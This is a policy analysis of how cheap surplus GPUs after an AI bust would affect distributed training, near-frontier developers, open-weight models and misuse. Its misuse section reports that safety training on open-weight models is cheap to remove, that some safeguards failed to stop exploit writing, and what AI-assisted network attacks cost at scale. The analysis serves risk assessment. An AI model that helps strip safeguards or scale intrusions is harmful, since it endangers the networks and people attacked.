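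Training takes more memory than inference because the chips also have to store proposed changes to the model's parameters and a record of earlier changes. A model with 72 billion parameters needs at most 144 GB to run, which fits on two H100s, but about 1,150 GB to train, which takes at least 15 H100s.

Researchers can run small experiments on separate servers and compare the results afterward. Marin, an open project with ten full-time staff, used this approach before its largest training run. It trained four models with 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% as much compute as the large run, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). In these small runs, the team found and corrected an instability that could have ruined the large one.

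Inference is also easy to divide among scattered chips, because each copy of a model serves its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the other copies. At one byte per parameter, even a model with 535 billion parameters fits in an eight-chip H100 server. But a single copy runs slowly when it is split across distant chips. BigScience's *Petals* lets people pool consumer GPUs over the internet to run models too big for any one of them, but it generates at most six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but an agent that had to write a million tokens to finish a task would need almost two days.

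Fine-tuning usually needs little compute but can need a lot of memory. Covenant-72B's developers fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many as they used for pretraining. That comes to roughly 4,500 H100-hours, or eight days on three eight-chip servers, and would cost about $14,000 at late-November rents. Developers can save memory by freezing the original model and training only a small set of added parameters, so one GPU can be enough to change a large model's behavior.

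In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Scattered machines can generate the attempts because doing so is inference, and they can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines did this over the internet in Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. Prime Intellect specializes in decentralized training, but it ran the project's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

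### How distant sites can train one model

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces how often chips at different sites have to exchange updates:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the other sites.
3. It reports how far each parameter has moved. If a parameter began at θ and ended at θᵢ at site i, the site reports θ − θᵢ.
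4. The system averages these reports, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

The update in step 4 also continues some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than plain averaging does. Merging every 500 steps cuts communication 500-fold, and the 2023 DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality. But the copies drift apart between merges, and they drift further with more sites. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training in one place.

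The loss from splitting up a run may be smaller when there are few sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds in simulations that splitting makes only a trivial difference unless there are many sites, memory is limited and links are slow. It also notes that nobody knows the exact loss at the scale of the largest models.

Google DeepMind's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets fast sites keep training without waiting for slow or broken ones. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gb/s. In tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for standard training. In simulations, the method would need 0.84 Gb/s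 of bandwidth between eight data centers instead of 198 Gb/s.

Douillard suggests that the method could turn "stranded resources into useful capacity", and two experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) support him. The first trained a model on two types of Google chip. The slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest, but the model was about as good as one trained with every site waiting for the others. In the second, extra chips joined for part of the run and then left, as idle chips might at night. With up to four times the usual number of chips, training took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% under the standard method. Both experiments used models with only two billion parameters, and Google controlled all the hardware.

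### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between two uses of these methods. Very large companies connect their own data centers, while communities of smaller participants pool chips over the internet. Prospects for the smaller participants depend on the internet runs, and Covenant-72B is the largest of these with detailed published results. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compared it with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in ordinary clusters:

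| Model | Where its developers trained it | Parameters | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, up to 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, up to 20 sites at once | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Ordinary cluster | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Ordinary cluster | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

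The operation counts are estimates from a standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, so Consilience, which its developers were still training, scored about what guessing would. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than K2 and Llama 2 on several other tests, such as completing everyday descriptions. Lidin and colleagues attribute those gaps mainly to different training data, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of training over the internet.

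Covenant-72B's participants spent very little time communicating. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes and then merged their results in about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time, with uploads limited to 110 Mb/s and downloads to 500 Mb/s. INTELLECT-1's chips were busy 82% of the time, although its model was much smaller. Covenant-72B's participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model, each rounded to two bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. At least 70 participants joined at some point, and none needed permission, because the system tested each contribution and rejected those that didn't help.

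The result is more impressive as engineering than as evidence that scattered chips can spread leading capabilities. Llama 2 was almost three years old, and a run of 10^26 operations would be about 200 times larger than Covenant's. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet in 2025 used about a thousandth as much compute as xAI's Grok 4. Each Covenant participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, which together rent for almost $1,400 a day. Twenty such participants have 160 chips, slightly more than two Blackwell racks hold, and in a glut someone could rent that many in one building.

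Home computers do much worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests that assume one GPU per participant on connections of 50 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. In one setting, ordinary DiLoCo kept the GPUs busy only 21% to 34% of the time. Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 500 kept them busier but made the model clearly worse at predicting text.

### One cluster or many sites

Marin's experience supports using a single cluster. In August 2026, the team began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for each token. Huxiu reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia racks, or 792 chips, and about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly six times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donated the compute, and the team planned to finish pretraining on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's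 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

The project had previously tried to train a smaller model on chips that their owner could reclaim at any time. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that one full-time employee wasn't enough to keep such a run going on "cobbled-together infrastructure", and that the team eventually moved to a stable cluster. He says the 535-billion-parameter run behaved "almost boringly well". The team had grown tenfold and improved its software by then, so the stable cluster explains only part of the improvement.

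Large companies gain more from connecting sites because they can pay for fast private links. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed it reached in a single data center. Li and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then used more than 100,000 across several buildings for Llama 4. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. A hyperscaler that bought several bankrupt neoclouds could therefore combine their chips more easily than dozens of small buyers could.

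Epoch AI thinks training over the internet could technically work even for the largest models, but doubts that organizers will gather enough chips this decade. The most powerful volunteer project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on donated computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, as many as training GPT-4 took. About 6,000 H100s could do the same, and a single large neocloud has far more.

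A glut would make it easier to gather chips for a training run over the internet, but it would also make a single cluster easier to rent, so most developers would have less reason to use distant sites. Combining clusters would still be useful when the available ones were too small. Four clusters of about 810 H100s each would be enough for the 10^25-operation run. If the efficiency loss grew at the rate Epoch AI cites, training would take about 118 days instead of 90. Decoupled DiLoCo's results suggest the delay could be much shorter.

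### Why inference can add capability

Agents have turned inference, which people used to treat mainly as the cost of serving customers, into a way to get better results from a finished model. An agent can reason for longer, check its work, or attempt a task several times and keep the best result. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of writing a working program on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and there is a test for whether the program works, the agent has a 65% chance of success with ten attempts and a 99% chance with 44.

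Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and many tasks have no reliable test. More attempts also can't help if the model has no chance of succeeding. But where they do help, a group with a good open-weight model and many chips can do things it couldn't do with the same model and only a few chips. Because the attempts can run on separate servers, the ability to make many of them is probably the most important capability that scattered chips could spread.

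### What a glut would add to cheap hosted models

Most people can already use a capable model more simply by paying a company that hosts one. At the $0.65 per million tokens that Silicon Data reported in late November, $100 buys more text than one person could read in three years of full-time work. To match that price, someone renting an H100 at $3.08 an hour would have to generate about 1,300 tokens per second. A chip can reach such speeds only when it handles many requests at once, and a small laboratory with one chip usually doesn't have as many as a company with thousands of customers.

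If the H100's rent fell to $0.50, near the cost of running it, its user would break even at about 210 tokens a second. But the hosting company's chips would get cheaper too, and competition would probably push its prices down further. For ordinary use, a glut would mostly lower the price of an already cheap service, and few customers would have reason to switch to their own chips.

A glut would matter more to people who want privacy or control over a model, though they would still need an open-weight model good enough for the job. Groups that run models all day would save the most. If each H100 generated 1,000 tokens a second, 1,024 of them could run about 20,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The chips would cost about $3,150 an hour at late-November rents, but only $512 at $0.50 per chip-hour. A group running these agents wouldn't need the expensive network of a training cluster and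 could spread the work over dozens of buildings.

The savings on training would be large but less unusual. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. If the H100's rent fell from $3.08 to $0.40, the cost of a training run would fall by almost seven-eighths, about as much as it would in a year and a half under that trend. The savings from better methods would also outlast the surplus.

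## How many more developers could train models close to the best?

Cheaper chips let a small developer train a model it could not afford before, but they also let the largest developers train a better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of both effects. A bust might spread a given capability to more developers, bring more developers close to the leaders, or both.

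### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The money buys b operations, and the operations produce a model with performance p, such as its accuracy at predicting text. Pilz and colleagues connect these quantities with two functions:

- b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price performance of hardware.
- p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the training algorithms.

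Combining the two functions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both improve over time, so each year it takes less money to reach a fixed level of performance (the access effect), and a fixed sum buys better performance (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers: a company that spends heavily to build the best models, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or academic with very little. As compute gets cheaper, the heavy spender reaches a new capability first, the second company follows, and the individual or academic reaches it last. By then the heavy spender has reached more advanced capabilities.

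They conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that many others will be able to reproduce them later. The time in between gives governments and companies a chance to prepare defenses. There are exceptions, because a developer may not notice what its model can do until after release, and some specialized models need hardly any compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, or roughly $200 worth of H100 time at late-November rents.

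### What changes when leaders cut spending

Pilz and colleagues first hold every developer's budget constant. They then let the leaders' budgets grow faster than everyone else's, as they had in practice, and the leaders pull further ahead. In a bust, the leaders' budgets might shrink while chip rents fall.

At $1.00 an hour instead of $3.08, the same money would rent about three times as many chips. A leading developer that paid market rents could cut its spending by two-thirds and still have as much compute as before. At $0.40, it could cut its spending by 87%. But leaders wouldn't get the full discount, because they own many of their chips and rent others on long contracts signed at boom prices.

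Suppose a smaller developer has a tenth of a leader's compute, and better algorithms make training six times as efficient each year. The smaller developer can match the leader's current model in about 15 months. If its chip rent falls to $1.00 and it keeps its budget, it needs eight months. But if the leader gets the same discount, the smaller developer stays 15 months behind, although both reach each level of performance sooner. If the leader is stuck with old contracts, the gap shrinks to eight months, which leaves only eight months to prepare defenses.

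A pause in the growth of the leaders' training runs could narrow the gap more than lower rents would. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the leaders kept their runs the same size for a year, developers with constant budgets would avoid falling another factor of five behind in compute, which is more than they would gain from rents of $1.00. The gap would be smaller partly because the best models had improved less.

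The gap would still be huge. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If it cut that by three-quarters, it would still spend about 46 times as much in a year as the Chinese startup Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to mid-2025. (Anthropic's figure includes serving customers, so the gap in research is smaller.)

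Small developers could catch up more easily if better performance stopped being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A bust might start because customers found cheap models good enough. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) consider it very uncertain how much of the market such models will take.

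### How much algorithmic progress a glut would be worth

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and then fitted this equation:

C = k log F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. (This b is unrelated to the one in the Pilz model.) Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which they used because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

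At that rate, a fall in rents from $3.08 to $1.00 cuts the cost of training by as much as 7.5 months of algorithmic progress would, since 12 × ln(3.08) / ln(6) = 7.5. A fall to $0.40 is equivalent to about 14 months. This assumes that the low rent lasts for the whole project, that the cheap chips work as well as the expensive ones, that every developer can use the latest algorithms, and that algorithms help small and large runs equally.

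The rate at which algorithms improve is very uncertain. Across the three Llama generations, Ho and colleagues found anything from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. They got a central estimate of ninefold by tracking the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. At that rate, a price drop to $1.00 equals six months of algorithmic progress. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, it would equal 19 months.

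The weakest assumption may be that better algorithms help all developers equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as runs get larger, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the older design to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a 29th as much to reach a higher one.

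A cheaper GPU-hour, by contrast, cuts the price of every run by the same percentage. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate a fall to $1.00 would equal more than two and a half years of progress. This estimate probably overstates the benefit to a serious developer, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters. But it suggests that a glut would help small developers more than the 7.5-month figure implies.

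Algorithms would keep improving during a glut. After a year of sixfold progress, with rents at $1.00, a training run would cost about an eighteenth as much as before. Once rents recovered, it would still cost a sixth as much.

### What a near-frontier model costs

A near-frontier model is one whose abilities are within about a year of the best available. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26. If a leading model took 10^26 operations in late 2025, and the number needed to match it fell sixfold over the next year, another developer could then match it with about 1.7 × 10^25. Rounded up to 2 × 10^25 operations, that run would take 14 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's top speed.

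The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The figure was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, another Chinese startup, based on the spending both companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

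This table assumes that the final run uses a sixth of all research compute. It also assumes 100 researchers at $350,000 each, roughly what Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The $15 million it includes for data is a guess.

| Yearly cost, in millions | Rent of $3.08 | Rent of $1.00 | Rent of $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $43 | $14 | $6 |
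| Other research compute | $217 | $70 | $28 |
| Staff and data | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| **Total** | **$310** | **$134** | **$84** |

A 68% fall in rents therefore cuts the total by only 57%, and an 87% fall cuts it by 73%. At a rent of $0.40, staff and data make up well over half of the cost. A bust that put AI researchers out of work could reduce that part too. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek already earn only about half as much as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

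The total is plausible but could easily be off by a factor of two. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, both less than the $260 million in the table's first column. But Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed in most training. At 25%, compute would cost 60% more than in the table.

Perhaps 20 organizations today would spend $310 million on training a general model, though thousands of companies could find the money if they had to. If, as a rough rule, halving the cost doubled that number, there would be about 46 at $1.00 and 74 at $0.40, assuming nobody's budget changed. Some would fail to produce a good model even with enough money, and all of them would need access to a large cluster.

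### What happened when rents fell after 2023

H100 rents halved between late 2023 and October 2025, which offers a partial test. Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations by about mid-2025. Only OpenAI, Google and the startup Inflection had reached that level by the end of 2023, but 12 developers had by mid-2025.

The lower rents explain little of this growth. Halving the H100's original rent of $4.70 an hour saved about $16 million on a training run of 10^25 operations, which can't have mattered much to most of the newcomers. Five of the nine were very large companies (Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and Saudi Aramco), and the other four (Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai) had raised large sums from investors. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and $4.1 billion on training alone in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That increase in spending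 gave Anthropic far more additional compute than the fall in rents did.

A smaller share of developers stayed close to the leaders. At the end of 2023, all three developers on the list had trained a model using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. By mid-2025, only five had: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Several of these compute estimates are speculative, and Meta's model was still in training. Chip ownership also became more concentrated as chip rental prices fell. The five largest hyperscalers held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and about 71% at the end of 2025.

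Counting training operations misses developers that build strong models with less compute. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, too few for the list, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Several laboratories built similar models within months of o1's release, in some cases with much less compute. They benefited from knowing that the method worked, and cheap chips contributed little to their success.

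The number of capable developers therefore grew mostly because of new money and borrowed ideas. A glut after a bust would come with much less new money, so the growth after 2023 is a poor reason to expect the same again. The number of developers with models above a fixed level of training compute may still rise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. At the mid-2025 ratio of nearly three models per developer, that would be about 40 to 110 developers, though many of their models would be well behind the best by then.

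### Open-weight developers

Open-weight releases can give a near-frontier model to people who could not afford to train one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. In hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

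The largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was announced by the Chinese startup Moonshot in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Open-weight developers have very different sources of funding. Nvidia and Alibaba sell the chips or cloud services that people use to run the models. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax depend heavily on investors. Mistral received €1.3 billion from the chip-machinery maker ASML, which wanted Europe to rely less on foreign technology. Marin uses donated compute. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Chinese government supplied about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI in China in 2025. Government money is probably the least likely to disappear in an American bust.

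Their main limitation is compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies can also stop publishing their models. By April 2026, Alibaba was leaning toward closed releases, and Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. A company under pressure to earn money might stop giving its models away even if training them became cheap.

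The US rule of November 19 showed how much one open-weight developer depends on rented chips. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to compute abroad, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one regular release a year, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If the other leading open-weight developers slowed as much, their average lag might grow from four months to about seven.

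This is good evidence that more compute would speed Moonshot up, but weaker evidence that cheaper compute would, because the rule may stop Moonshot from renting advanced American chips at any price. A glut would do more for open-weight developers such as Mistral, whose countries the rule doesn't target, but most of the best open-weight models come from China.

### Distillation

Open-weight developers partly make up for their lack of compute through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways to distill American models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

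Distilling a model is cheap. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens of text. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes about 540 H100-hours, or less than $2,000 at late-November rents. The student scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics exam, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the method needs a good model to start from, and pretraining that model is expensive.

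Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match a leading model with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on benchmarks but worse on other work. They still need large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of tasks, and that takes a lot of compute. Cheap chips would help with both the reinforcement learning and the original pretraining.

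Cheap chips would not help a developer get answers from a model whose owner refuses to supply them. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person cited by The Business Times. The new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing access to chips and American models at the same time.

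Distillation makes followers dependent on the leaders' spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training better models after a bust, other developers could catch up with the existing models but would have no better ones to distill. They would also have fewer discoveries to copy and would have to pay for more experiments of their own.

### Cheaper chips against lost investment

Chatham House describes two possible outcomes of a bust. Smaller competitors might buy cheap compute and hire laid-off engineers, or the established companies might buy the infrastructure, hire the talent and become even harder to catch. Both are plausible, and which one happens depends largely on who still has money.

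On the rough estimates above, about 20 organizations would pay for a near-frontier model at today's rents, and 46 would if rents fell to $1.00. If the bust also halved every organization's budget, only 23 would pay at $1.00, and if budgets fell by 57%, the cheaper chips would add no developers. At $0.40, 37 would still pay with halved budgets, and budgets would have to fall by 73% to cancel the gain.

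Budgets wouldn't fall equally. A startup that raises money every year could lose nearly all of its budget when investors leave, and no plausible drop in chip rents would make up for that. A profitable company or a government program could keep its budget and get two or three times as much research for the same money. A bust is therefore likely to replace some of today's developers as well as add new ones. If the glut were moderate and the loss of funding severe, there could easily be fewer developers than before.

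For everyone else, how many developers survive matters less than whether the survivors publish their best models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all stopped publishing theirs, 20 new developers with closed models would not make up for the public's loss, but one well-funded developer that kept publishing could, even if the total number of developers fell.

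## Would cheap compute increase misuse?

A glut would probably increase hacking, mainly by letting existing attackers try more targets. It would have much less effect on fraud, influence campaigns and biological weapons, because the price of compute rarely limits them.

Even hacking can grow while chips get more expensive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The price of renting a B200 chip rose by almost half between late August and late November. The NCSC thinks attackers' costs fell largely because they could combine cheap open models, or access from illegal resellers, with widely available hacking software that lets AI agents work by themselves.

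### Safeguards on open-weight models

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards that fail. It loses these options once it publishes the model's parameters. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Removing Llama 2 Chat's safety training cost $200. Even if all of that was chip rent, a fall in rent from $3.08 to $0.40 an hour would save only $174, which would hardly change who could do it.

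Some models need no such changes. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, because someone would have to teach the model what it never learned. Moonshot took this approach with K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material left in. K3 had solved only 33.3%, so leaving the material out removed about a sixth of the improvement.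 Cheap chips would make it easier to retrain the model on the missing material, but it lost so little skill that few attackers would need to.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

AI-generated text is already almost free. At the average late-November price of $0.65 per million tokens, a million 300-word scam messages would cost about $260. The scammer would still need accounts to send them from, a way past spam filters and somewhere to receive the money. An influence campaign needs people to believe and share its posts, and more chips don't provide an audience.

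Some attackers may have lost interest in AI-written scams. Among the misuse Anthropic detected, use of its models to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. The law firm thinks attackers have moved on to more useful applications. But Anthropic can detect only misuse of its own models, so scammers may have switched to other companies' models.

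Live fake video could be an exception because it takes far more compute than text. If an hour-long call needed a whole H100, it would cost about $3 now and 40 cents in a deep glut. The saving would make no difference to someone trying to steal millions from one company, but it could matter to someone calling thousands of households, most of which hang up.

### Biological weapons

AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only hacking, and AISI warns against generalizing from it to other abilities. For biological weapons, the argument depends more on which steps compute could make easier.

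A biological attacker would need dangerous knowledge, materials, a laboratory and practical skill. A model might provide some of the knowledge, but a long conversation with one already costs less than a dollar, so cheaper chips would save the attacker little money. The model's usefulness depends on what it knows and whether it refuses to answer, and Semafor notes that the guardrails on open models can be removed in biology as well as in hacking. Cheap chips would not provide the materials or practical skill, or speed up laboratory work.

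Compute could matter more for specialized models that predict or design biological molecules. Training a model with 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold would cost about $216,000 now and $28,000 near the price floor, so a small group could more easily afford one during a glut. The group would still need suitable data and a laboratory for testing its designs.

A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, so the number of attempts matters less than whether anyone capable makes one. The more worrying effect of cheap compute may therefore be indirect. Kembery warns that cheaper training makes malicious actors more likely to gain dangerous capabilities. They wouldn't have to train a model themselves. If more developers could afford to train strong models, it would be more likely that one of them published a model with dangerous biological knowledge.

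### How well open-weight models can hack

AISI compared open and closed models on two tests. The first had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

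Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed it six and seven times out of ten. K3 was much weaker at exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

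The open models then improved quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed AISI's hardest one. The best closed models had moved further ahead by then. With their safeguards turned off, both OpenAI models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) broke into a network with no deliberately planted weaknesses in every completed run. An attacker who wants this ability needs access to such a model without its safeguards, and surplus chips would not provide that access.

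### More attackers or more attacks

The NCSC expected some time ago that AI tools would make more governments and criminals able to break into computers. A chip glut would add little to this, because an attempt is already cheap. AISI estimated that one run at The Last Ones, using 100 million tokens, cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. A lack of skill has kept many people from attacking networks, and better models and ready-made hacking software can make up for some of that.

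Cheap compute would have a larger effect on how many networks one group could attack. If a group's model had K3's one-in-ten success rate and each attempt cost $46, the group would spend about $460 for each network it broke into. If token prices fell in proportion to chip rents, from $3.08 to $0.40, it would spend about $60. Either amount is trivial for one target, but the cost of breaking into 10,000 networks would fall from $4.6 million to about $600,000. Alternatively, the group could attack nearly eight times as many networks for the same money.

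Real attacks would be harder. In AISI's test, the model started with access to a network that had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attack. The NCSC reports that today's AI hacking tools are easy to detect, so repeated attempts on a real company might well set off alarms. A ransomware group would also need time to negotiate with each victim, so it could run short of staff before it ran short of chips.

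### What it costs to find an unknown weakness

The NCSC has not seen AI-assisted attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness. The price of compute could matter most in searching for unknown weaknesses, and one such search involved HAWK, a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

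The attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. No working system used HAWK, and larger keys are still impractical to break. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack extended well-known tools and required no fundamentally new mathematics. If that is typical, anyone who can pay for a long search with a good enough model may be able to find other weaknesses.

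A government would hardly notice a bill of $100,000, but a criminal group might, especially since it would also have to pay for searches that found nothing. If one search in ten succeeded, each discovery would cost $1 million now and about $130,000 in a deep glut. This table compares the costs of different kinds of misuse, assuming that they all fall in proportion to H100 rents:

| Task | Rent of $3.08 | Rent of $1.00 | Rent of $0.40 |
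|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a model's safety training (Llama 2 Chat) | $200 | $65 | $26 |
| Writing a million scam messages | $260 | $84 | $34 |
| Breaking into one simulated network | $460 | $150 | $60 |
| Breaking into 10,000 such networks | $4.6 million | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| One search like the HAWK project | $100,000 | $32,000 | $13,000 |

The savings on the HAWK project are the least certain. Anthropic sets its own prices and could refuse to serve an attacker, who would then need an open-weight model as good at this kind of mathematics as Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's success in attacking networks doesn't show that it could do the mathematics.

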